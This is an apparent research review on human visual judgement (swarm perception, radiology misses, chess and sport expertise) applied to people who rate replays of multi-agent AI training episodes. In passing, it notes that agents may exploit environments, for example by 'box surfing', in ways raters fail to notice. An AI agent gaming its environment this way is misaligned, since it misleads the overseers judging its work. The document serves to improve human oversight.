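Viewers also make the opposite mistake and see a purpose where there is none. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a short film of two triangles and a disc moving in and around a rectangle with a door-like opening. They asked 34 students to describe what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people.

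Later experiments found some of the cues behind this impression. In *The psychophysics of chasing*, Gao, Newman and Scholl (2009) asked people to find a disc that was chasing another among several discs that moved at random. People found the chase easily when the pursuer headed almost straight for its target, but often missed it when the pursuer approached less directly.

*The Wolfpack Effect* (Gao, McCarthy and Scholl, 2010) showed that people can see pursuit where there is none. Several arrow-like shapes moved at random but always pointed towards a moving disc. To viewers, the shapes seemed to be hunting the disc as a pack. This impression made a real chase in the same display harder to detect, and people who steered a disc kept away from the shapes that pointed at it.

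Replay software often draws agents as arrows, so a rater could easily see the same illusion. Five robots that each keep a camera pointed at the same box may look like a team closing in on it, even if none of them responds to the others. The predator-prey experiments in the previous section could mislead a rater in a similar way, because the trained predators were often together at a capture but rarely gained anything from hunting as a pair.

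Webster and Amos found the same mistake in their crowd experiment, in which students tried to tell recorded pedestrians from simulated ones. Seven students commented that real people move with purpose, in remarks such as "The real ones knew where they were going". But the walkers who gave them that impression were simulated and followed a rule for choosing a path. The students overlooked the purpose of the actual people crossing the hall, some of whom had stopped to stand in groups. Seven out of 384 is a small number, but comments were optional and could be about anything.

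### Telling real groups from simulated ones

Webster and Amos based their experiment on the earlier one with fish. In both experiments, the researchers first checked that the simulated groups matched the real ones on two standard measures.

Polarization measures how far the members of a group face the same way. To calculate it, draw each member's heading as an arrow of length 1, add the arrows end to end, and divide the length of the result by the number of members:

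polarization = |sum of the N heading arrows| ÷ N

If everyone faces north, polarization is 1. If half face north and half face south, their directions cancel out and polarization is 0. If half face north and half face east, it is about 0.71.

Nearest-neighbour distance measures how tightly the group is packed. It is the distance from each member to the closest other member, averaged over the group.

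Researchers can calculate polarization and nearest-neighbour distance for each frame and then average them over the film, so the order of the frames doesn't affect either average. A simulation can therefore match a real group on both measures even if its members turn too sharply or too smoothly, which a viewer may well notice.

Herbert-Read and colleagues filmed schools of a small fish, the Pacific blue-eye, in a round tank from above. They built a simulation in which each fish responds to its neighbours within a certain range. By changing that range, they could match the polarization and spacing of schools of both small and large fish. They showed viewers ten real and ten simulated fish side by side as moving dots and asked which school was real. Each viewer saw six pairs.

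Eighteen researchers who study collective motion took the test first, and they could pick out the real fish at the first attempt. Then 1,775 members of the public played it online. If these players had been guessing, about 55 would have scored either 0 or 6. Significantly more did, so players could see a difference, but they did not consistently choose the real fish.

The 119 online players who played more than once chose the real fish more often the second time, on average. Their first and second scores were weakly correlated (0.24). Players who had taken the simulation for the real school tended to do so again, which would fit their having a settled idea of how fish move. Players who got all six pairs right usually mentioned the arrangement of the group and the smoothness of the paths.

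The students in the crowd experiment had an even more misleading idea of the real thing. Those who saw the films in pairs averaged 1.6 out of 6, or 27 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for those who saw the films one at a time. It may seem odd that people did worse when they could compare the films directly. But a comparison makes differences easier to see, and someone who has the labels the wrong way round will make more mistakes the better she sees the difference. (The second group were older engineering students, which might also have affected the scores.)

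The students had the labels the wrong way round because they expected real people to walk smoothly and keep their distance, as the simulated walkers did. They also cited rapid movement as a sign of the simulation, although in Webster and Amos's calibration runs the simulated walkers averaged 1.63 metres per second and the real ones 1.17. Webster and Amos speculate that video games with unrealistic crowds may have shaped the students' expectations.

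The fish researchers probably did better than the public because they had watched many schools that they knew to be real or simulated, although they may also have had sharper eyes. If experience explains the difference, raters who are new to a group of agents should benefit from watching labelled examples of sound and faulty episodes before they start judging. Without that training, a rater may be able to tell every faulty replay from a sound one but consistently approve the faulty one as better.

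### Recognising a group's behaviour through noise

People can recognise what a group is doing even when most of its members are doing something else. *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, 2017) tested this with videos of 2,048 simulated robots. In each video, some robots gathered at a point (rendezvous), moved together in one direction (flocking) or spread out (dispersion). The rest moved at random, and the viewer had to name the behaviour.

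The 72 viewers, whom Walker recruited online, first saw each behaviour with half of the robots moving at random. Each time a viewer recognised a behaviour, the share of robots moving at random in the next video of it rose halfway to 100 per cent, first to 75 per cent and then to 87.5. After a wrong answer, the share dropped halfway back towards 50. On average, viewers could still name the behaviour when 85 per cent of the robots were moving at random, which left about 300 robots taking part. The true average is probably a little lower, because a lucky guess counted as recognition.

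Rendezvous was the easiest behaviour to recognise. Viewers who took longer to answer were better at recognising flocking, probably because the robots needed time to settle on a direction, but taking longer made no difference for dispersion. Several viewers said they had let their eyes go out of focus and waited for a pattern to appear.

This ability is impressive, but it could mislead someone looking for faults. If 85 per cent of the robots in a warehouse drove at random, a viewer could still truthfully report that the group was gathering at a point. Correctly recognising a group's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that most of its members are working properly.

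Viewers also saw patterns that weren't there. In six of the 24 videos, every robot moved at random, and viewers identified these correctly less often than videos of any of the three behaviours. Part of the reason may be that successful viewers had also seen videos in which 97 or 98 per cent of the robots moved at random, which would look almost the same. Still, when viewers were unsure, they seem to have leaned towards reporting some behaviour.

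Seiffert, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *Motion perception of biological swarms*, studied which features people use to recognise a swarm. They showed students a short clip of a recorded school of 256 fish, drawn as dots, and asked them to memorise it and then pick it out of two clips. In each trial, the researchers replaced some of the dots with others that moved at random. They also made scrambled clips by shifting every fish to a different place while keeping its speed and path. If people recognised a school only by the movements of individual fish, scrambling shouldn't have mattered.

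Scrambling the schools did make the task harder. The 16 students whose results counted were right 89.3 per cent of the time with real schools and 80.5 per cent with scrambled ones. To be right 75 per cent of the time, they needed about 18 dots (7 per cent) to follow the fish in the real clips and about 46 (18 per cent) in the scrambled ones. The 7 per cent is an estimate, because the researchers tested nothing between 0 and 13 per cent. The random dots also moved much more slowly than most of the fish and kept disappearing, which must have made the fish easier to pick out. A malfunctioning robot among others of the same model wouldn't stand out so clearly.

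A second experiment suggests that viewers see a swarm's overall flow rather than its detailed internal structure. Four experienced observers judged which way a group of dots was moving or turning. They needed 6 per cent of the dots to follow the pattern when the dots formed a rotating square, 12 per cent for a school of fish and 14 per cent for dots that spiralled from random positions. The school, which holds together without a rigid shape, was only slightly easier to judge than the spiral. Two of the observers were authors or collaborators, and with only four observers, the small difference between 12 and 14 per cent doesn't mean much.

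People also disagree about whether they are looking at a swarm. Harvey, Merrick and Abbass (2018), in *Assessing Human Judgment of Computationally Generated Swarming Behavior*, showed 30 people 144 simulations of 100 moving dots. The dots followed different combinations of three rules: approach neighbours, avoid colliding with them and match their direction. For each simulation, viewers judged whether the dots were swarming, whether they were grouped and whether they were generally moving in the same direction.

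Viewers disagreed about every simulation. About 90 per cent saw a swarm in the most convincing one, and about 5 per cent saw one in the least convincing. Most viewers recognised swarming in the simulations that earlier calculations had classed as swarms, but some wanted more evidence than others. Viewers were also more likely to call faster dots a swarm.

Viewers took longer to judge whether the dots were moving in the same direction than to judge whether they were grouped or swarming. Many leaned towards the screen only when judging direction. Harvey and colleagues suggest that people judge grouping and swarming from a general impression but look at individual dots to judge direction. If that is right, asking raters whether a team "looks coordinated" encourages them to answer from a general impression, and asking about particular agents might get them to look more closely.

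When the dots approached one another and matched direction but had no rule against colliding, they merged into one, two or three overlapping clumps. The dots were as tightly grouped as possible, but generally no more than half of the viewers called them grouped. Viewers seem to have mistaken each clump for a single dot because the display drew the dots on top of one another. In a replay, ten agents on the same spot could likewise look like one, unless the software separates them or shows a count beside them.

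### Recognising a group from a few of its members

A replay may show only part of the group, because the camera is too close or the robots can't all send their positions. Brown, Goodrich and colleagues argue in *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction* that a viewer can make up for seeing fewer agents by watching them longer. Their example is a swarm that can either fly as a flock or circle in a ring. Looking at their own plots, they judged that they could tell which it was doing by watching 20 per cent of the agents for two time steps, or 2 per cent for 20 steps. They did not test other viewers.

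In *Limited Bandwidth Recognition of Collective Behaviors in Bio-Inspired Swarms*, Brown and Goodrich (2014) provide more systematic evidence, using a program. They gave a simple classifier the turning speed and number of neighbours of a few agents out of 100. Once the swarm had settled, the classifier could tell a ring from a flock very accurately, even with data from only one agent. Five seconds after the start, it did extremely badly because many swarms first formed a long flock and only later turned into a ring. In a different simulation, where the two formations were harder to tell apart, it needed more than ten agents and repeated samples to do well.

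The program's success shows that a few agents can carry enough information to identify these two formations, but a person might not pick that information up. Walker's second study suggests that people do less well when they see only part of a group. Walker asked 26 people to watch 256 simulated robots on a touch screen and draw an outline of where the swarm would be at the end of a 30-second trial. The score was the area shared by the drawing and the final swarm, divided by the area covered by either of them. An outline that contained the whole swarm but was twice its size would score 50 per cent.

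People who saw every robot averaged 50.5 per cent. Two other displays showed only a few selected robots, called leaders. People averaged 45.5 per cent when the leaders were at most eight robots around the edge of the swarm, and 46.9 per cent when they were spread through it. A fourth display replaced the robots with a cross at the centre, an ellipse around the whole swarm and a smaller ellipse around its middle half. People averaged 51.2 per cent with this display, although most said they preferred to see every robot. An ellipse can therefore replace the robots when the question is where the group will end up, but it would be useless for finding two robots that are blocking each other.

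People predicted dispersion best, although a different behaviour was the easiest to recognise in the first study. They averaged 65.8 per cent for dispersion, 43.1 for rendezvous and 40.0 for flocking. The scoring may explain some of this difference, since a swarm that has gathered at a point covers a small area, and a drawing only slightly to one side can miss most of it. Flocking was especially hard to predict early. Drawings made in the first 15 seconds averaged 25.4 per cent for flocking, compared with 63.1 per cent for dispersion.

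Sometimes the whole group disappears behind a wall or when the camera cuts away. In *Characterizing Motion Prediction in Small Autonomous Swarms*, Alzihabi, Elkin-Frankston and colleagues (2023) asked people to follow a small swarm until it disappeared and then click to estimate its hidden movement. Participants underestimated the time and were less accurate about the position when the swarm had been following a complex path. Eye tracking showed that their eyes followed swarms on curved paths more closely than swarms on straight or wavy ones. But the eye movements and the clicks sometimes led to different conclusions about how well people were doing, so recording a rater's gaze can't replace asking her where she thinks the robots went.

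## How trained readers search images and what they miss

A radiologist's work is much like a replay rater's. Radiologists search crowded images for faults that most of the images don't contain, and a fault may be tiny, faint or of a kind they weren't expecting. Their mistakes are unusually easy to study because hospitals keep the images, which others can reread, and because surgery, an autopsy or a later scan sometimes shows what was there.

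Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, puts the everyday error rate at 3 to 5 per cent of examinations, while studies that look back at old images find errors in about 30 per cent on average. When most patients are healthy, a reader can be right nearly every time by reporting no abnormalities. Many of the studies of old images start from patients who turned out to be ill, which probably explains much of the gap.

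Even in radiology, the answer treated as correct is often just the opinion of other experts, and knowing the outcome affects what they see. Brady cites a 1993 study of old mammograms (breast X-rays) from women whose cancer came to light later. Reviewers who read them blind found signs of cancer in 41 per cent, while those who knew about the later findings saw signs in 75 per cent. Someone who already knows that a team of agents failed may also find it easy to point to the moment when a rater should have noticed.

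The comparison with replays has limits. Lungs have the same parts in every patient, and radiologists learn a long list of what can go wrong with them, whereas newly trained agents can fail in ways nobody has listed. A coordination failure is also often spread over time, while a tumour stays in one place. And no test for coordination failures is as decisive as a biopsy is for cancer. Radiology therefore helps explain how careful people miss visible faults, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many a replay rater would miss.

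### Three ways to miss a fault

An eye tracker records where a reader's gaze rests and for how long. Kundel, Nodine and colleagues used one while radiologists searched chest X-rays for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, they then sorted the missed nodules by whether the reader's gaze came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule (about 3.4 centimetres on a screen 70 centimetres away) and whether it stayed there for more than 600 milliseconds.

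| Error | What the eyes did | Share of misses | A similar miss in a replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Never came near the nodule | About 30% | The rater never looks at the blocked doorway |
| Recognition | Rested near it for under 600 ms | About 25% | She glances at the doorway and moves on |
| Decision | Rested near it for over 600 ms | About 45% | She watches two robots hesitate and decides that nothing is wrong |

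The radiologists had therefore looked at about 70 per cent of the nodules they missed, often for a long time. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of lung cancer detection, cites an average viewing time of 3.1 seconds for nodules that readers looked at but missed. The shares vary, however. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, researchers have traditionally thought that the three errors are about equally common in images of bone, breast and lung.

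Sorting the errors matters because they need different remedies. A marker on the screen might help a rater who never looks at the doorway, but one who watches the robots hesitate and still approves the replay needs a better idea of what a deadlock looks like.

Researchers don't agree on where the line between recognition and decision errors should fall. Williams and Drew (2019), in *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, put it at one second instead of the older 600 milliseconds, which would turn an 800-millisecond look from a decision error into a recognition error. They also describe an experiment by Cain and colleagues, who recorded thousands of searches and derived a cut-off from the data. It was about a quarter of the usual value, and there was little sign of two separate kinds of error. The results fitted a simpler account, in which a viewer gathers evidence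 for as long as she looks at something and reports it once she has enough.

A fixed cut-off also treats fast and slow readers alike. Williams and Drew report that experts spent less time on nodules than trainees did, so more of the experts' misses were classed as recognition errors. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) describes another experiment, in which radiologists talked through their search aloud. The researchers counted fewer decision errors when they went by what the radiologists said instead of how long they looked.

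Some faults are too faint to see even when the viewer looks in the right place. *Changes in Visual Attention Patterns for Detection Tasks* (2026) puts these in a separate category. Its six observers missed 44 per cent of the targets on average, and more than half of those misses involved targets that the analysis classed as not visible to them. Under the older rule, such a miss could count as any of the three errors, depending on where the observer looked.

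Whether a reader has "looked at" something also depends on how much she can see around the point she is gazing at. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) cites one study in which readers detected nodules best within 3.5 degrees of that point, and another in which detection fell by half at 5 degrees. Both studies used chest X-rays, and the distance would be different for robots on a screen.

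Asking readers where they looked can't replace tracking their eyes. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds, then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked. A rater who sincerely reports checking the far corner of the arena may be reporting only where it would have been sensible to look.

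Showing readers where their gaze had lingered has sometimes helped. In one study, radiologists' performance improved by 16 per cent when they got a second look at an X-ray with those places marked. But Wu and Wolfe also cite experiments in which feedback about eye movements didn't help, so it isn't clear that a gaze tracker is worth buying for people who review replays.

### Faults that nobody mentioned

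In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe adapted the basketball experiment's gorilla test for radiologists. They asked 24 radiologists to search five lung CT scans for nodules while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. A CT scan is a stack of images, each showing a thin slice of the body. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, spread over five slices. Twenty radiologists didn't notice it, and 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. The radiologists who missed it spent nearly six seconds on the five slices but only about a third of a second looking at the gorilla, so Wu and Wolfe consider most of these misses recognition errors.

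The researchers also tested 25 people with no medical training, and none of them saw the gorilla. Only four of the 49 participants noticed it, which *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) notes is too few to show whether expertise helped. The paper also reviews a much larger online survey of anaesthetists, with a gorilla's head hidden in a chest X-ray. Only 34 of 699 reported it, and experienced doctors did no better than inexperienced ones.

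In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) tested whether radiologists miss abnormalities they ought to report, unlike a gorilla inserted in a lung scan, which they may be right to ignore. They asked 50 radiologists to mark lung nodules in a series of CT scans. The last scan also showed swollen lymph nodes and a breast tumour 9.1 centimetres across, visible on 17 of the scan's 66 slices. Questioning afterwards showed that 66 per cent had missed the tumour and 30 per cent the lymph nodes.

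To check that the findings were easy to see, the researchers showed the same scan to 30 other radiologists with a list of possible abnormalities to tick. This time, only 3 per cent missed the tumour and 10 per cent missed the lymph nodes. None of them ticked either finding on a normal scan, so the list hadn't simply made them more willing to report these two things.

Experience made no visible difference to whether radiologists found the tumour. Those who found it had left medical school 12.8 years earlier on average, compared with 12.1 years for those who missed it. Neither chest specialists nor radiologists who were good at finding nodules were more likely to see it. The tumour's position probably mattered, because it lay outside the chest wall, while the lymph nodes were inside, near where the radiologists were searching.

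The experiment used a single case and the two groups worked under different conditions, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But Hults and colleagues cite a similar result from ordinary practice, in brain scans of 60 patients with known lesions. Radiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients.

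Hults and colleagues object to calling all such misses inattentional blindness. Strictly, the term applies only when the viewer had no reason to expect the object, and radiologists know that they should report anything important. In the tumour experiment, someone who noticed the lymph nodes might also have started looking for other surprises. The distinction affects how to address the misses. Some people are reliably better than others at dividing their attention between things they know they must watch for, so an employer could select for that skill. But tests of cognitive ability hardly predict who will notice something truly unexpected, so Hults and colleagues suggest adding a reviewer with different expectations or a different task.

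If the instructions for a replay review describe box surfing and ask about it directly, raters will probably find most of the clear cases. That isn't evidence that they would notice an exploit that nobody has described yet.

### Missing the second fault

Finding one abnormality makes a radiologist less likely to find another in the same image. Radiologists have long called this satisfaction of search, on the theory that a reader who has found something feels satisfied and stops. Brady cites a review of 1,269 errors at a US Army medical centre that put 22 per cent of them in this category.

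The standard experiment uses two versions of an X-ray that shows an abnormality, identical except that one has an added nodule. If readers detect the original abnormality less well when the nodule is there, the nodule must be responsible. Early studies of this kind found that radiologists spent as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one, which is evidence against their stopping early. Many researchers now prefer the neutral term "subsequent search misses".

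Eye tracking also counts against early stopping as the main cause. In one study of chest X-rays, readers had looked at about 90 per cent of the abnormalities they missed. In simple laboratory searches for Ts among Ls, people never looked at about half of the second targets they missed. Adamo and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because radiologists know where abnormalities tend to be, while the Ts can be anywhere.

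Two other explanations each have some support. Finding one target may make the reader better at spotting others of the same kind but worse at spotting different ones. In a simulated baggage check, people missed fewer second items when the two were identical, though they still missed some. Alternatively, the first target may use up attention and memory that the reader needs to find the second. People missed fewer second targets when the first one disappeared from the screen as soon as they found it.

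Part of the effect is a statistical illusion. When an image has two targets, people usually find the easier one first. The "second" targets are therefore harder than average, and people would miss more of them even if finding the first had no influence. Adamo and colleagues compared four ways of calculating the effect from the same data. The effect size varied considerably with the method, from 0.93 to 1.63, but was large with all four.

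Attention also lapses after a person sees a target, and she is more likely to miss a second target she looks at 200 to 500 milliseconds later. A reader can look again at an X-ray because it stays on the screen, but a second fault in a replay might be over before the rater looks again. A rater who spots a collision should probably pause the replay, note it and go back a second or two.

In radiology, neither checklists nor computer programs that mark suspicious areas reduced missed second findings. Making the first target disappear did help in the laboratory. A reviewer could try something similar by watching a replay again with the agents from the first fault faded out, but this would hide the connection if the first fault caused the second.

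### When faults are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they know what to look for. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It matters for replays because well-trained agents may make mistakes in very few episodes.

Signal detection theory offers one explanation. If faults are rare, a suspicious-looking replay is more likely to be a false alarm, so a sensible rater wants more evidence before she reports it. If she only wants to maximise her number of correct verdicts, and p is the prevalence, her best criterion is:

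c = ln[(1 − p)/p] ÷ d′

Consider the rater from the first section, whose d′ of 1.53 stays the same in every row of this table.

| Prevalence | Best criterion (c) | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 78% | 22% |
| 10% | 1.44 | 25% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 3.00 | 1% | Under 0.01% |

At a prevalence of 1 per cent, she would be right most often by reporting almost nothing. A real rater is unlikely to go that far, but low prevalence still favours reporting fewer faults. This calculation treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss were 99 times as bad, her best criterion at 1 per cent would return to 0, and she would find 78 per cent of the faults again. Raters therefore need to know how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

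Radiologists seem to change how much evidence they need before reporting an abnormality. In some studies of missed second findings, readers found fewer abnormalities but raised fewer false alarms, as if they had become more reluctant to report anything. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* cites a Norwegian study of women whom readers called back for more tests. As the readers spent longer at the task, they called back slightly fewer women with cancer, and their false alarms fell by more.

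Rarity may affect the search as well as the verdict. In the experiments on second targets, people who expected another target searched for longer. A rater who has watched 200 replays without faults may look less carefully at the next one, which would lower her d′ too.

### What experts see at a glance

Experienced radiologists can learn a lot from an image before they have time to search it. When Kundel and Nodine showed them chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds, too briefly for them to move their eyes, the radiologists were about 70 per cent accurate. With unlimited time, their accuracy was nearly perfect.

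In later experiments with mammograms, radiologists could tell normal from abnormal better than chance after a quarter of a second, but they did no better than chance when they had to mark the suspicious place. They could also tell normal from abnormal better than chance from an image of the other breast, which had no tumour, and from mammograms taken three years before any obvious sign of cancer. Wu and Wolfe conclude that something about the texture of the tissue is abnormal and that experts have become sensitive to it.

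In the terms of the first section, these radiologists could classify an image without being able to locate the fault. An experienced rater who feels that a replay is wrong but can't point to anything might therefore be right. But relying on her hunch would be risky. Judgments that are better than chance can still include many mistakes, and a radiologist's hunch rests on long experience of similar images, whereas agents can change their whole way of playing between training runs.

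The first glance seems to help mainly by guiding the search that follows. Williams and Drew report that readers look at 57 per cent of breast cancers and 33 per cent of lung cancers within the first second. But briefly showing radiologists an X-ray before they searched it saved only a little time and did not improve accuracy.

### Moving through a stack of images

Reading a CT scan is the closest thing in radiology to scrubbing through a replay (dragging it backwards and forwards). The radiologist scrolls through the body with a mouse wheel, seeing one slice at a time. A chest scan can have 1,000 slices. Lung nodules between 4 and 10 millimetres across take up at most 0.01 per cent of the scan's volume and appear on only a handful of slices, so a nodule isn't on the screen for most of the search.

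Drew and colleagues found two search styles among the 24 radiologists in the gorilla study. Drillers kept their eyes on one part of the lung and scrolled quickly through its depth, then moved to another part. Scanners scrolled slowly and moved their eyes across each slice. Drillers found more nodules, and about 30 per cent of their misses were search errors, compared with 60 per cent for scanners.

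Movement may explain the difference. As the reader scrolls through the slices, a blood vessel slides across the screen, but a nodule suddenly appears and disappears. Sudden appearances attract attention, so a driller is well placed to notice the nodule.

Drilling may not be the cause of the better results, because the drillers also read more CT scans in a typical week. The drillers' advantage also hasn't appeared in other kinds of scans. In scans of the abdomen and pelvis, they were no more accurate than scanners. Readers of breast tomosynthesis, which also produces a stack of slices, moved quickly through the depth while letting their eyes wander.

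In a replay, time takes the place of depth. A driller would watch one doorway while scrubbing through the whole episode, then repeat this for the next doorway. A scanner would play the episode slowly and look around the arena. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods with replays. Drilling should suit brief events in a fixed place, such as a box that suddenly moves, but it would be a poor way to follow a hand-over that starts in one room and ends in another. Scrubbing backwards also shows effects before their causes, a problem that doesn't arise when scrolling through a lung scan.

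Readers don't search the whole stack of images. In one study that Wu and Wolfe cite, radiologists searched only 26 per cent of the lung on average. That part contained 75 per cent of the nodules, so they evidently knew where to look, but the rest were in areas they hadn't searched. Brady adds that many abnormalities missed outside the main area of interest are on the first or last image of a series, perhaps because readers aren't paying full attention at either end. Raters who skip the opening seconds of an episode could miss the moment when one agent takes a teammate's tool.

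Readers generally find more abnormalities and raise fewer false alarms with stacks of slices than with flat images, because organs no longer overlap. But stacks take much longer to read, and in one comparison readers found tiny calcium deposits in the breast more easily on a single slice than in the full stack, probably because the deposits are hard to see unless the reader looks straight at them. Similarly, a small change in a replay may be easier to find in a few well-chosen stills than in the full recording.

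Radiologists comparing a mammogram with an older one from the same woman were about 15 per cent faster and about 6 per cent more accurate when they switched between the two in the same place on the screen than when they viewed them side by side. This was mostly because their eyes no longer had to travel back and forth. The same method may help raters compare replays of two episodes with the same starting position, at least until the agents' paths diverge.

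### What experts do better

Expertise mostly helps readers detect and interpret the faults they have learned to look for. In *Inspecting the Retina* (2026), experienced eye doctors diagnosed photographs of the retina more accurately than novices did, but they were no better at telling a left eye from a right one. In *Eye-Tracking as a Lens into Expertise Development in Visual Search*, Papesh, Hout and colleagues (2025) trained people in the laboratory to find subtle anomalies. The trainees' detection improved with experience, and improved faster when the training concentrated on perception. They also became quicker to reach the anomaly and to recognise it.

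Skill at searching one kind of image doesn't automatically transfer to another. *Layered Development of Visual Search Expertise in Architects* (2026) tested experienced architects, less experienced ones and novices on X-rays. The three groups had similar d′ values, and the experienced architects took longest. An experienced radiologist, or an expert in another game, might be no better than a beginner at judging a new kind of agent.

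Job titles are an unreliable guide to skill even within radiology. *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels* (Alexander, Waite and colleagues, 2026) tested nine untrained people, 11 radiologists in training and six senior radiologists on finding the nodule in each of 148 chest X-rays. Some of the trainees beat some of the seniors, so the researchers regrouped everyone by accuracy. On average, the best group found more than half of the nodules and the worst found fewer than a quarter.

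The best readers were quicker than the worst when the nodule was obvious and slower when it was extremely subtle. The worst readers tended to guess after about eight seconds, however hard the image was. If replay raters behave the same way, a short time limit would hurt the best raters most on subtle faults.

Older studies often describe experts as looking at less of the image because they know which parts they can skip, but Alexander and colleagues found this only with easy images. With difficult ones, their best readers looked at more of the image than the others, perhaps because they knew that each X-ray contained a nodule and trusted themselves to find it. *Eye-tracking biomarkers of clinical expertise in ECG interpretation* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Experts reached the important regions sooner and returned to them less often,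 but they looked at more regions and made more fixations in total. Making few eye movements is therefore not a reliable sign of skill.

There is less evidence on false alarms. Every X-ray in the study by Alexander and colleagues had a nodule, so no reader could wrongly report one in a healthy lung. Many other comparisons report only overall accuracy, which mixes hits with false alarms. These studies don't show whether an expert rater would waste less of an engineer's time on false alarms than a novice who found as many faults.

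Experience doesn't reliably help people notice things they weren't looking for, and can even make them worse at it. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in one of the prints during a fingerprint-matching task. Professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. Robson and Tangen see this as a sign of skill, since the analysts had learned to filter out whatever didn't matter for the match. But in a simulated traffic stop, about 33 per cent of experienced police officers missed an unexpected gun on the dashboard, compared with 58 per cent of trainees.

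Experts also disagree with their own earlier readings. Brady describes a 2010 study in which three experienced radiologists re-read 60 scans of the abdomen and pelvis without seeing the original reports. Their new readings differed in a major way from 26 per cent of the reports written by colleagues and 32 per cent of those they had written themselves.

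## How expertise changes what viewers see in sport and games

A football match or a chess game is closer to an agent replay than an X-ray is, because the players respond to one another and a viewer must judge from their moves whether they are playing well. Psychologists have studied experts in both for decades. Much of what those experts see seems to depend on having met similar situations before, so their expertise may help less when they judge agents that play in unfamiliar ways.

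### Chess positions, real and random

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed chess positions for five seconds to a master, a strong club player and a beginner. Each player then tried to rebuild the position on an empty board. For middle-game positions from real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When the researchers scattered the same pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

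Chess masters, like everyone else, can hold only about five items in short-term memory. But they recognise familiar groups of four or five pieces, which Chase and Simon call chunks, and each chunk takes up only one item. Five chunks are enough to rebuild most of a middle-game position, but scattering the pieces breaks up the chunks.

The master also had trouble with some of the real positions. He complained that they looked "unreasonable", or that he couldn't get the sense of them because the players were in the middle of exchanging pieces. On nine calmer positions, his score rose from 62 to 81 per cent. These positions may simply have been easier to remember, since the club player's score also rose from 34 to 49 per cent and the beginner's from 18 to 33, so the master's improvement may not mean that the odd positions had kept him from using part of his expertise.

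Three players are too few to reveal a small difference, and later experiments did find one. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collects 13 experiments with random positions. In all but Chase and Simon's own, the strongest group remembered more pieces than the weakest. Stronger players remembered about one extra piece for every 400 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. A player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one that the opponent scores. With real positions, the difference was about five pieces for the same gap in skill. Strong players didn't seem to get their extra piece by guessing, since they put no more pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did. Gobet and Simon think that a few familiar patterns appear by chance even on a random board, and that someone who knows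 more patterns will spot more of them.

Experts' small advantage in recalling scrambled material also appears outside chess. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found that experts did better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. The average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for weak results that probably went unpublished. For sport it was 0.30, but this came from only three studies and was not statistically significant. Two of those studies used shuffled sentences about baseball or hockey and the third used climbing routes that nobody could climb, so none tested memory for players' positions on a field.

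Trained agents rarely behave at random, so their play probably falls somewhere between the real and random chess positions. A rater who knows a similar game should keep some of her advantage over a beginner, and nothing in the chess results suggests that she would do worse than one. But the chess studies tested memory and did not ask players to judge which side was better off. A rater who remembers where six robots stood may still not know whether they were working well together.

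### Reading a game in progress

Sports psychologists often test anticipation by stopping a video at a critical moment, such as just before a tennis serve, and asking viewers what will happen next or what they would do. In another version, they hide part of the picture. *The role of domain-specific and domain-general cognitive functions and skills in sports* (Kalén, Bisagno and colleagues, 2022) pooled 142 studies of 8,860 competitive athletes who had taken these tests or more general tests of thinking. Higher-skilled athletes scored 0.59 standard deviations better overall.

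The gap between higher-skilled and lower-skilled athletes was widest for decision-making, at 0.77 standard deviations, compared with 0.39 for basic mental functions such as processing speed. If scores are normally distributed, a higher-skilled athlete picked at random would beat a lower-skilled one about 71 per cent of the time on a decision-making test and 61 per cent of the time on a basic one. The gap was also wider when the test used material from the athletes' own sport. Kalén and colleagues found no evidence to support choosing players by general cognitive tests, and only 11 of the studies had looked at later performance. These results favour choosing raters through a trial with replays of the game in question over a general test of attention.

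These were players, however, and players see the game differently from people who watch it. A player reads an opponent's posture from a few metres away and reacts at once, while a coach watches many players from the side and has time to think.

Belgian and Australian researchers have tested how well coaches judge whole teams from video. They filmed under-15 five-a-side games from a corner of the pitch and showed four clips to 65 people, from coaches of national-level teams to people with no experience of team ball sports. After each clip, the viewers answered two questions, such as which team took up more space or which was better at sharing the ball. They could name either team or answer "about the same". The researchers used satellite tracking and video analysis to determine the right answers, and the teams always differed by at least 30 per cent on the measure being judged.

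Experienced coaches matched the data on a median of four questions out of eight, the same as novice coaches and people from other team sports. People from individual sports matched it on three. Someone choosing at random among the three answers would get between two and three right on average. The difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance, so experience may help a little. Some of the answers counted as right are also debatable. Technical skill was scored by how often players completed their passes, touches, shots and dribbles, and a coach might reasonably admire a difficult pass that failed. But the space a team covers is a matter of measurement, and the viewers' answers about space were no more accurate than their answers about skill.

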